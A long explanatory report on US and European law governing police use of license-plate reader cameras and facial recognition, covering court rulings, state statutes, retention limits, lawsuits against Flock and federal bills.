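In most of the other cases, courts have ruled that police didn't need a warrant. In September, a federal court in California decided *United States v. Riley*. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched two cities' cameras and obtained four photos from each city. The court held that eight photos couldn't reveal the defendant's full route or his private associations, according to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search," District Court Rules* (2026).

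The day after the Kyle ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit arguing that San Jose's network violates the state constitution. The defeat was notable because California's constitution, unlike the federal one, expressly protects privacy. In November an Ohio court also found that police didn't need a warrant for plate-reader data, according to *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera Data* (Frank, 2026).

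Later that month, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning, according to *Flock cameras score Fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sexual activity had cited her ruling to challenge the plate-reader evidence against him. Hill had warned that growing networks could become like "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city." Lewis replied that a court "must rule on the facts as they are" and that Flock's system provided only a snapshot of a car on a public road.

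Matthew Tokson, a law professor, reads the trend differently, arguing in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. He wrote this two weeks before news of the Alabama ruling, and the federal decisions since *Chatrie* don't yet show a clear trend in that direction. *Chatrie* reopened the question, but Hill is still in the minority.

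State courts can also base their rulings on state law rather than the Constitution. In September 2024, a court in McClain County, Oklahoma, suppressed plate-reader evidence because it found that state law prohibited the technology's use, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024). The legislature could undo that kind of ruling by changing the law, which it couldn't do if the ruling were based on the Fourth Amendment.

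Appeals courts will probably decide which view prevails. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard arguments on the question on July 29 and hadn't ruled by mid-September. In Texas, a man convicted in connection with five armed robberies appealed in October over police use of Flock cameras to track him (Jones, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*).

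### Is there a workable line?

The number of sightings seems like an obvious place to draw a line, and it explains some of the rulings:

| Case | Location records | Source | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | About 101 a day, for a week or more | Cell towers | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | About 60 in two hours | Google | Yes |
| *Martin* | 3 photos | Flock's database | No |
| *Riley* | 8 photos | Cameras in two cities | No |
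| *Schmidt* | 475 and 325 photos in four and a half months | 176 cameras in one city | No |
| *Kyle* | More than 50 sightings in a month | Flock's national network | Yes |

*Schmidt* doesn't fit this pattern. Norfolk's cameras photographed the two drivers an average of about 104 and 71 times every 30 days, more often than Flock's national network recorded Kyle. The comparison isn't exact, because the city's 176 cameras stand in 75 clusters, according to Ban the Cams' *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city is unconstitutional* (2026), and several cameras may photograph the same car as it passes. If every camera in a cluster did, the drivers were sighted about 44 and 30 separate times every 30 days, which is still far closer to Kyle's total than to the three photos in *Martin*.

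A limit based on the number of sightings would also be hard for police to follow. Before searching a month of records, an officer doesn't know whether she will get three photos or 50, so she can't tell whether she needs a warrant. Kagan made the similar point in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search can't depend on what police find.

Courts could look at camera density instead. Norfolk has about one cluster of cameras for every 0.7 square miles of land, and the judge in *Schmidt* didn't consider the network extensive enough to make its use a search, which implies that using a denser network might be one. Adding cameras could then turn a city's use of its network into a search, even if officers queried the records the same way as before. Density within one city also doesn't explain *Kyle*, in which the sightings came from several states.

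A limit on the period police can search would be easier to apply, because an officer chooses the dates before she searches. A court could let police look up a car's location for the day of a crime without a warrant but require one to search a month of records. This would fit *Kyle* and probably *Riley*, but it is the kind of grace period that Kagan rejected for phones. A court could adopt it only if it decided that plate records differ enough from phone records for the mosaic theory to apply, which would make the amount of data police take matter.

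Even a search limited to a short period can take in everyone who drove past a camera. When a detective asks which vans passed a hardware store around two in the morning, she covers only an hour but collects records on every driver who went by. Her question resembles the one police asked Google in *Chatrie*. The simplest rules would be to require a warrant for every search of stored plate reads or for none. The first would protect drivers much better, while the second would leave their protection to legislatures and police departments.

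### What a warrant rule would change

A warrant requirement would have stopped Alaniz, who had no evidence of a crime when he searched a month of Kyle's travels. The detective could probably get a warrant for the van, since she is investigating a burglary and has a time and a neighbor's description.

Even with a warrant, her search for every white van near the store might be open to challenge, because a warrant has to be specific and this one would cover many people whom nobody suspects. Smalley reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi held, for a similar reason, that warrants for every phone connected to a cell tower were unconstitutional. *Chatrie* did not decide whether area-wide warrants are valid, so a court that required a warrant for plate searches would still have to decide what the warrant could cover.

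A warrant requirement would force police to search much less often. San Jose's officers alone ran about 820 plate searches a day in late 2025. If each search needed its own warrant and each application took an hour, the paperwork would occupy about 100 officers full time. One warrant could cover several searches in the same case, which would reduce the burden, and police could still search without one in an emergency such as a kidnapping. But officers could no longer check a weak hunch in seconds. Police value the system partly because it allows such searches, and preventing them is the main reason to require a warrant.

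### What it would leave untouched

Requiring a warrant to search stored plate records would not stop hot-list alerts. An alert shows where a car is now, so police don't need to search for where it has been. A warrant requirement would not have protected the family in Sherwood, Arkansas, whom officers held at gunpoint over a misread plate.

Suppression also does little for people whom police never charge, because it keeps illegally obtained evidence out of a trial. An innocent driver may never learn that an officer searched her records, and if she does, she would have to sue.

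Most importantly, requiring a warrant to search plate records wouldn't stop the cameras from recording everyone. Hackers could still steal the records, and a later government could use them under different rules. The drivers in *Schmidt* are therefore asking for more than Kyle won. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* supports them by arguing that the city's use of its plate-reader program is itself a search. If the courts extended that argument to recording each car, warrants could hardly solve the problem, because police can't show probable cause for every driver who passes a camera. Cities would have to persuade a court that the recording was reasonable without a warrant, or record much less.

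## Laws and court rulings on police facial recognition

Whether the detective in the hardware-store burglary could search for the burglar's face would depend on where she works. In Montana she would need a warrant, and in a city with a ban she couldn't search at all, but in most states no statute would stop her. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts 15 states that limited police use at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. The figure of "nearly two dozen" in ID Tech's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025) isn't comparable, because it includes laws on commercial use. Some of the 15 states limit police use very little. Oregon and New Hampshire, for example, only forbid police to combine facial recognition with body cameras.

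Congress has set no limits of its own. In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Under the bill, agencies could use it only if Congress explicitly authorized it (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026).

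### Bans and the ways around them

In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of facial recognition. Two years later, at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities had limited government use of the technology, according to The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021).

Some governments soon weakened their bans on police facial recognition. Virginia replaced a ban on use by local police with guidelines that allow broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022. A New York bill to ban police use passed a state senate committee by 5 votes to 2 in 2025 but still needed another committee's approval, according to Biometric Update's *New York senate committee advances ban on police use of biometric surveillance*.

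Police can also get around a ban by asking someone else to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Austin police had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighboring department after their city's ban, and that San Francisco police had asked other agencies for at least five. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, supports bans but warns that cities have to watch for such workarounds.

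A city can forbid its officers to request or use facial recognition searches run by outsiders, but the rule is hard to enforce if nobody mentions that software was used. In Kimberlee Williams's case, two police departments heard only that someone had "recognized" her.

### Scanning crowds in Europe

The European Union's AI Act treats live facial recognition much more strictly than retrospective searches. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to:

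- find specific victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, or missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- find suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for these purposes, police can use it only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They need approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency they can start immediately but must request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

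In Paris, the detective couldn't use live facial recognition to look for her burglar, because ordinary burglary isn't on the list. London's practice would also be hard to fit within these rules, because the Met's watchlists hold thousands of images and the Act allows police to look only for specifically targeted people.

The Act also bans using AI to build galleries by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security footage. Clearview built its gallery by scraping.

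Britain has left the EU and has no comparable statute. The limits on police facial recognition there come mainly from human-rights, equality and data-protection law. In *Bridges*, decided in August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had scanned him in Cardiff before Christmas in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018.

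The court found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force had also prepared an inadequate data-protection assessment and had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court didn't ban live facial recognition. It held that the benefits had outweighed the small effect on Bridges himself, so police could use it again with clearer rules.

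Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's rules. In February 2024, the cameras wrongly flagged Thompson near London Bridge as he was going home from volunteering. He is a community worker who tries to keep young people away from knife crime. By his account, officers held him for more than 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them identification. They then let him go.

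Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court ruled for the Met in 2026, so the force could keep using the cameras under that policy. A policy can be clear enough to be lawful and still let an officer trust the software over a man's identification, so the ruling doesn't mean that officers treated Thompson well.

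In December 2025, the British government began consulting on a new law. It asked which uses should need independent approval and proposed a new body to oversee police use of facial recognition and similar tools. A law could set limits that a chief constable couldn't change by rewriting a policy.

### Which crimes justify a search and who approves it

Most American laws deal with retrospective searches. Laperruque lists six states that limit searches to serious crimes: Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah and Vermont. The limit means fewer innocent people appear on candidate lists, but it does not protect people in the most serious cases, where a mistaken arrest can lead to the longest time in jail.

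Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first states to require a warrant for a face search, with exceptions such as emergencies. Maine and Massachusetts have looser rules that require probable cause or a court order. The Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* says Montana's law effectively prohibits live facial recognition on police body cameras because an officer can't get a warrant for each passing face.

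Laperruque argues that requiring a warrant wouldn't hinder useful searches much. Police usually search for someone recorded on camera committing a crime, and the picture gives them probable cause. An officer who wanted to identify everyone at a peaceful protest would have no such evidence.

This is a strong argument that warrants can prevent misuse, but it also shows why they may do little to prevent errors. The judge would rule before the software suggested anyone, deciding whether the person in the picture probably committed a crime. A judge could have properly approved the search that led to nearly every wrongful arrest described earlier.

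Warrant laws differ in whom police may search for and when they need a warrant. Montana allows searches for witnesses as well as suspects. Laperruque warns that if one person committed an assault at a protest, police could treat dozens of people nearby as potential witnesses and identify them all. Utah doesn't require a warrant at airports, public schools and some other places, or when officers have documented reasons to suspect that a specific person threatens to commit a violent felony. Laperruque thinks the last exception could allow police to scan whole crowds.

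The EU's AI Act has weaker approval rules for retrospective facial recognition searches than for live ones. For a retrospective search, police must request approval from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours afterward. They don't need approval for the first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime, which would cover a detective's search using store video. Most of the known American wrongful arrests involving facial recognition began with that kind of search.

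The Act also generally requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although a country can exempt police if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Separate checks could catch some errors, since several independent reviewers are more accurate than one.

These rules for retrospective searches aren't in force yet. They belong to the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for this kind of system to December 2, 2027. It did not postpone the ban on live use.

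### What has to support a match

Seven states prohibit police from arresting someone based solely on a face match: Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia and Washington. Laperruque considers this rule too weak because the match could still be nearly all the evidence. For example, a detective could add a lineup in which the witness picks the same look-alike as the software.

California considered a similar rule, but several men whom police had wrongly arrested after face searches thought it gave officers too much leeway, according to Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*. The state had not enacted the rule by the end of 2024.

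A federal judge in Kentucky has ruled that the Constitution also forbids arrests based only on a facial recognition match. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using what appeared to be a fake Texas driver's license. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile (Uniting Now, 2026, *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*).

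Osorio alleges that Kilmer chose him without investigating further, although he and the man at the bank looked very different. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. Under the Florence police department's policy at the time, Kilmer was supposed to treat a match as only a lead.

Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer* and denied Kilmer immunity at this stage. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

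The judge also found good reason to think that no one would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. That could help Robert Dillon, who alleges that the investigator in his case withheld evidence from the judge. But *Osorio* is an early ruling by one trial judge that doesn't bind other courts, and Osorio still has to prove his allegations. The ruling also leaves room to argue about what counts as corroboration. A detective might say that he compared the faces himself, as the detective in the Angela Lipps case did.

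Detroit has much more specific rules because of its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams and the ACLU. As Laperruque and Royal Examiner describe them, Detroit police must:

- train officers in the technology's risks before they use it
- find other evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup
- use a different photo in the lineup from the one the software returned
- keep the match secret from the witness
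- have more than a search result before applying for an arrest warrant
- tell defendants about the search and how police used it

Requiring other evidence before a lineup deals directly with the look-alike problem. Using a different photo helps less, since it shows the same face.

The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* reports that Detroit police have run 91 percent fewer facial recognition searches since 2023, and attributes the drop to policy changes and the settlement. Running fewer searches reduces the chances of suspecting the wrong person, but it may also leave some crimes unsolved.

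A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports. A separate bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 759* (2026), would only require the attorney general to study police use of facial recognition and recommend a statewide policy. Sponsors of legislation there want to understand how police use the technology before they decide on limits, according to Janoski's *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (2026).

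### What the defense is told

A defendant who knows about a face search can ask how clear the probe image was, whether anyone altered it and who else was on the candidate list. Five states require prosecutors or police to disclose such searches: Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey and Washington. New Jersey's rule came from its courts, which in June 2026 decided how much information the defense can get.

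Prosecutors had charged Tybear Miles with a 2021 murder in Jersey City. An informant who hadn't seen the shooting watched a video recorded about two blocks away and recognized a man he knew as "Fat Daddy." He gave police the man's Instagram username, and they ran a facial recognition search with the profile photo. The defense later received the results of two searches, each with ten candidates. Miles ranked eighth in one, and photos of him filled the first five places in the other. The state police had no record of a request in the case, so it wasn't clear who had run the searches.

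A trial judge ordered prosecutors to give the defendant, Miles, 13 items, including the facial recognition software's source code, because a defendant in an earlier case had won access to the same items. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that an informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway and that they wouldn't use the facial recognition match at trial.

In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court that prosecutors had to reveal which facial recognition tools police used and how they used them. This information could help Miles, the defendant, challenge witnesses who identified him or argue that someone else committed the murder. The court declined to set a fixed list of disclosures for every case, but said a fair trial would usually require at least this basic information. Miles can't get the source code yet because he hasn't shown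 that he needs it.

This is a sensible compromise. The candidate list and the probe image are easy to understand and provide, and they would have exposed problems in many of the known cases. The source code is harder to interpret and wouldn't show that a detective had ignored an alibi.

Defendants elsewhere often get less information. Lesley writes that police sometimes say only that they identified a suspect through "investigative means." A defendant who suspects a face search may not be able to prove it, and courts have rejected some requests for information as "too speculative." When Willie Allen Lynch appealed in the Florida drug case mentioned earlier, the court ruled that he hadn't shown that the undisclosed evidence would probably have changed the verdict. The software had given his match only one star. In a New York case over a stolen pair of socks, prosecutors refused to release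 information about the search, calling it a trade secret.

### Ban it, regulate it or leave it to the police

Lesley wants a ban on police facial recognition at every level of government, arguing that it is too powerful for police to use without abuse. She cites a review of 15 search requests made over a year in New Orleans, 14 of which concerned Black suspects. Black people would therefore bear most of the errors, though the figure isn't evidence that the searches were wrong. The best reason for a ban is that softer rules depend on the officers they are meant to restrain. Detroit, Florence and Jacksonville Beach all told officers that a match was only a lead, but officers there still arrested innocent people. A ban also prevents police from using the technology to identify peaceful protesters, which would become easier if its accuracy improved.

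Supporters of regulation think police can keep the most useful searches and give up the rest. The Policing Project's checklist for state laws would limit searches to serious felonies and to identifying people who are missing, dead or incapacitated. It would require a warrant and a trained reviewer, and forbid using the technology to identify suspects who are minors or to track people's movements. Laperruque makes the best argument for this approach, which is that a picture of a crime already gives police grounds to search, so the limits would barely hinder honest investigators. The Federation of American Scientists adds that better rules for users are much easier to introduce soon than unbiased software, but warns that having a person check the match isn't enough.

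The best police argument against tight limits is that a face search resembles an anonymous tip, which police can check without asking a judge. Waiting for a judge could matter if a violent suspect is still at large. In NJSACOP (2025), New Jersey's police chiefs also objected to giving Miles the source code of software that had played "only a minimal role" and that prosecutors didn't plan to use at trial. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, though that figure doesn't show how many suspects were guilty or how many of them police would have found without the searches.

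Comparing a match to a tip is fair as long as police treat it like one, but not when a detective cites a "93% match" as evidence in a warrant application. Police could still follow the lead under a rule that requires independent evidence before an arrest, so the case against that rule is much weaker than the case against a ban.

### Which rule would have stopped which error

The known cases make it possible to compare the rules, although no one can be sure how officers would have responded to them:

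| Rule | Wrongful arrests it would probably have prevented | Wrongful arrests it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on police searches | Robert Williams, Lipps and Dillon, if it covered every agency involved | Jason Killinger, whom a casino's software identified |
| Searches only for violent crimes | Robert Williams, Lipps and Osorio | Porcha Woodruff and Christopher Gatlin |
| Warrant before a search | Few, because police usually had a picture of a suspected crime | Most |
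| No arrest on a match alone | Randal Quran Reid and Osorio | Robert Williams, Dillon and Woodruff, whom witnesses picked from lineups |
| Other evidence before a lineup | Robert Williams and Dillon | Lipps and Kimberlee Williams, because police held no lineup |
| Disclosure to the defense | None, because it comes after the arrest | All, though it could have shortened some cases |

The most effective rule would combine two of these by requiring police to have evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face before they hold a lineup or apply for a warrant. A detective's own comparison of two photos wouldn't count as such evidence. This rule would have covered Lipps and Kimberlee Williams as well as Robert Williams, Dillon and Osorio.

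It still might not protect someone like Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail after police ran a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Bad luck or careless police work can produce other misleading evidence. A minimum standard for probe images would have stopped that search before it produced a name. Officers should also have to tell the judge about evidence that points away from the suspect, such as the plate-reader results in Dillon's case.

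The rule would have to apply to every match that police rely on, including those from private companies. According to *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2026), Killinger's case began when a Reno casino phoned the police to report that its software had positively identified him as a man it had barred months earlier for sleeping there. A law that covered only police searches wouldn't have required the officer to check the match.

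## Laws, contracts and company rules on plate readers

No federal law deals specifically with police plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026). What the detective can learn about the white van therefore depends on her state's law, her city's contract and the settings the vendor offers. Even strict rules have gaps. Quick deletion, for example, makes it harder to trace a driver's past movements but doesn't help a family stopped over a misread plate.

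### How long police keep reads

New Hampshire has one of the strictest limits. Police there must delete a read within three minutes, with exceptions such as a read that leads to an arrest. A reader can still alert police when a stolen car passes, but officers have almost no past reads to search. If the hardware store were in New Hampshire, the van's read would probably have been deleted before anyone discovered the burglary.

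Other states let police keep reads much longer. Virginia's 2025 law set a 21-day limit, while Georgia's 2018 law allowed 30 months. California's main plate-reader law sets no limit for local police, so San Jose could keep reads for a year. In Washington State, the Senate version of a 2026 bill allowed 21 days and the House version 72 hours, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee weighs limits on license-plate readers*.

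The number of reads in a database at any time is roughly the number of reads per day multiplied by the retention period in days. San Jose's cameras made about 988,000 reads a day in 2024. The table applies that rate to different periods and adds a hypothetical driver who passes five cameras a day and goes to the same mosque every Friday:

| Retention period | Reads in the database | Reads of this driver | Fridays on record |
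|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2,000 | Usually none | Usually none |
| 48 hours | 2 million | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 7 days | 7 million | 35 | 1 |
| 21 days | 21 million | 105 | 3 |
| 30 days | 30 million | 150 | 4 or 5 |
| 1 year | 361 million | 1,825 | 52 |
| 30 months | 900 million | 4,560 | 130 |

A year of plate reads makes it obvious that a driver worships at a mosque, while an officer with only seven days of reads can't tell whether the driver worships there or went once for a wedding. Deleting reads sooner also leaves less for a hacker to steal. But it does little against an officer who searches constantly, as Asad Zahir allegedly did, because such an officer can save the results each week and build up a long history.

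Police have good reasons to want to keep plate reads longer. A victim may report a crime weeks late, and a detective may not connect three burglaries until the third one. If the burglaries happened over two months, a database that deletes reads after 30 days would no longer hold those from the first.

Not every long retention period serves an investigative need. In 2024, San Jose's digital privacy officer said of the year-old data that there was "no need for that information" and that the city attorney's office had required it, according to Reason's *San Jose's 'Creepy' and 'Deeply Intrusive' ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional*. The city later cut retention to 30 days, which removed about eleven-twelfths of the stored history.

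### Flock's seven-day default

On August 13, 2026, Flock announced changes including a default retention period of seven days. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, wrote that over 90 percent of police searches "without a full plate" take place within a week. That figure leaves out searches for a known plate, which detectives use to trace a suspect's past movements, so it doesn't show how much police would lose with a shorter retention period.

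For longer cases, Flock is adding Evidence Mode, which lets a detective preserve particular reads for an active investigation. The ACLU thinks this could be an improvement if police keep only the reads they judge to be evidence. If the software instead preserves everything a search returns, the detective's search for white vans would also keep the records of three innocent drivers.

Flock's new default retention period applies to new police customers, and private customers keep their own terms, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers*. Existing customers keep their current retention periods. More than 5,000 agencies already use Flock, so the change may have little effect unless many of them adopt it. The Institute for Justice (2026) called the package "window dressing" for this reason, and because nothing in it requires a warrant.

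Langley says each community should choose its own retention period. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) answers that companies shouldn't be "deciding how much privacy we deserve", which is an argument for legislation. Still, defaults can influence cities. When San Jose shortened its retention period, it chose 30 days, which was Flock's default at the time.

### Limits on purpose and sharing

A law can forbid police to use plate readers for immigration enforcement or to watch protests, but the software can detect a banned search only from the reason the officer enters. In June 2025, Flock said it would block searches that broke state law, such as abortion-related searches in Illinois. According to the ACLU, officers found that they could enter "investigation" or "hehehe" instead.

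The August changes let a city choose the offenses for which other agencies can search its cameras. A city could, for example, allow searches for stolen cars but block searches for immigration enforcement. This should stop an honest officer who doesn't know the city's rules, but not one who selects a false offense.

A ban on sharing outside the state is easier to enforce, because the software can block every out-of-state account, whatever reason the officer gives for the search. Such bans in other states would have kept their cameras from being included in the Texas search for a woman who had an abortion. But a ban doesn't stop a local officer from running a search on behalf of someone outside the state, and it depends on correct settings. The city council in Pflugerville, Texas, suspended its cameras after records showed that more than 400 agencies had accessed its system when only 83 were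 authorized, according to the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*.

Police argue that they need wide sharing because criminals cross city and state lines. Plate readers helped California police catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers in the past year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *'Don't Flock me'*. These cases support having the cameras, but they don't show that every agency needs access to every other agency's reads. A state could allow outside searches only in kidnapping and murder cases.

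### California's SB 34 and the lawsuits against Flock

California passed SB 34, also called the ALPR Privacy Act, in 2015. It allows public agencies to share plate data only with other public agencies. In 2023 the state attorney general explained that "public agencies" includes only California agencies, not federal or out-of-state ones. The law also requires operators to protect the data and publish a privacy policy, and it lets people sue if a violation harms them.

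Enforcement began slowly. The ACLU and EFF sued the Marin County sheriff in 2021 for sharing data with ICE and out-of-state agencies. In a settlement the next year, he agreed to stop. In October 2025, the attorney general sued El Cajon for sharing its data with police in other states. According to the complaint by Gibbs Mura, he said that once the data leaves California, "we no longer have any say over how it is used or shared."

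Drivers filed that complaint in a February 2026 class action against Flock. They accuse the company of letting outside agencies search California data, pressing its customers to share and failing to secure the system. Flock says it takes legal compliance "extremely seriously," Courthouse News reported.

The litigation has since grown. Judge Vince Chhabria appointed lawyers in June to lead a combined federal case over the same kind of sharing, according to Bursor & Fisher (2026), one of the firms he chose. On November 25, Daniel Javorsky, the first plaintiff named in the February suit, and four other drivers sued Flock in a state court in Alameda County. Richards (2026), in *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*, describes two of their newer allegations:

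- In April 2025, the California Highway Patrol ran a search for ICE that reached 845 California agency databases.
- In May 2025, Flock agreed to give the Border Patrol an account.

The drivers want at least $2,500 per violation. If a court found one violation for each of a million drivers, Flock would owe $2.5 billion, far more than the nearly $1 billion the ACLU says Flock has raised from investors. The allegations remain unproven, and the case had not settled as of December 3.

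The drivers may also have trouble showing they have a right to sue. In July 2026 a California appeals court ruled in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network* that a plaintiff must show actual harm, not just a technical violation or a worry about privacy, according to McGuireWoods' *California Court Rules Automated License Plate Recognition Law Requires Actual Harm* (2026). Another panel had reached a very different conclusion in February, according to Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print*. Two of the five drivers in the new suit say they have changed how they travel, and one of them no longer drives to protests. Those claims could help them show actual harm if the court follows *Mata*.

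By early September 2026, California had failed for the fifth year in a row to enact new plate-reader rules, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

### Warrants, audits and penalties

Legislatures can require a warrant even where courts decide that the Constitution doesn't. In September 2026, the Institute for Justice released a revised model bill that would require a warrant for most searches of past locations. It would also limit retention, sharing and the use of current location data. The ACLU had released its own model law in February, with strict rules for plate readers, and recommends deleting reads after 48 hours.

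Audits can uncover searches that officers have already made for personal reasons. Flock is requiring all police customers to use its audit tool by the end of 2026, and the software will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews them. Officers will also have to enter a case code except in emergencies, and the software will flag emergency searches for review. A lockout could stop an officer after days of stalking instead of months, but only if the software detects the pattern.

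The ACLU wants an independent test of the tool, because nobody knows whether it catches 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent. Legal audit requirements depend on having enough staff to do the audits, and Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice says Norfolk's auditors are understaffed. He also says agencies across Virginia are breaking the state's plate-reader law.

Outsiders can also check how police use plate readers when agencies publish their policies and searches. According to Langley, more than 1,500 agencies have a public Flock page showing their policies and search activity. That is less than a third of Flock's police customers. A monthly total of searches can't show that one officer searched for his ex-wife every day. A full log can, but if it includes plate numbers, suspects may also learn from it that police are looking for them.

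Penalties can deter misuse, as Zachary Klein's five-year prison sentence may do in Texas, but they depend on someone discovering the misuse and a prosecutor deciding to act. Fixed damages like those in SB 34 help because drivers can rarely calculate the harm from an unlawful search in dollars.

### Cities that ended their contracts

Of these controls, only removing the cameras prevents wrong alerts, misuse and mass recording together, and only on the roads those cameras covered. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have canceled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them. Even if all were Flock customers, they would make up less than 2 percent of the company's police customers.

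Cities gave different reasons for dropping plate readers. Mountain View, California, shut off its cameras after discovering outside access that its police said they hadn't approved. Washington Terrace, Utah, backed out over residents' privacy concerns. Appleton, Wisconsin, ended its contract partly to give the council time to write better rules, so it may not have rejected the technology for good. Plymouth, Minnesota, where police boxed in Joel Feder's borrowed Range Rover, voted to cancel in September 2026.

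Other places, including San Jose, kept their cameras despite opposition. Cleveland extended its contract for six months and plans to seek bids for a new vendor in 2027. Athens County, Ohio, renewed after a public meeting about residents' concerns.

Changing vendors may fix a problem with one company's security or sharing settings, but the new vendor's cameras would also record every car. Tallahassee, Florida, avoided this continued recording by suspending its contracts with both Flock and Motorola. Even a city without police plate readers may have readers in store parking lots, and its residents still pass cameras in neighboring towns.

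### The Senate hearing and the federal bills

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the cameras on September 23, 2026. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation of Flock in August. He invited the chief executives of Flock, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, but none testified, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* that Hawley criticized the manufacturers for relying on police agencies to catch their own misuse.

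The senators heard from Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida woman whom police wrongly arrested over a fatal crash. A Flock camera had photographed her car three miles from the site, according to *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026). Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice called a warrant requirement "the bare minimum" and said it wouldn't stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car. Chad Marlow of the ACLU said the best protection was to ban plate readers altogether.

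Senators from both parties voiced concern, though Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, said that she had seen the cameras help save people in danger as well as cases of abuse. House members had introduced at least four bills by then:

| Sponsor | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Tim Burchett, Republican | Ban federal agencies from buying or operating systems that track people by plate, face or other biometrics |
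| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | Tie some transportation money to state bans on plate readers, except for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people |
| Thomas Massie, Republican | Bar federal money for the cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security |
| Keith Self, Republican | Restrict federal money and require a warrant for federal use of local Flock data, except in emergencies |

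In October, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban plate readers, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*.

Self's warrant rule would apply to federal agents, so it wouldn't stop a local officer from searching for an ex-girlfriend. Krishnamoorthi's bill would pressure states to end most local uses, but its exception for stolen vehicles would still allow the kind of alert that led to the gunpoint stop in Sherwood, Arkansas.
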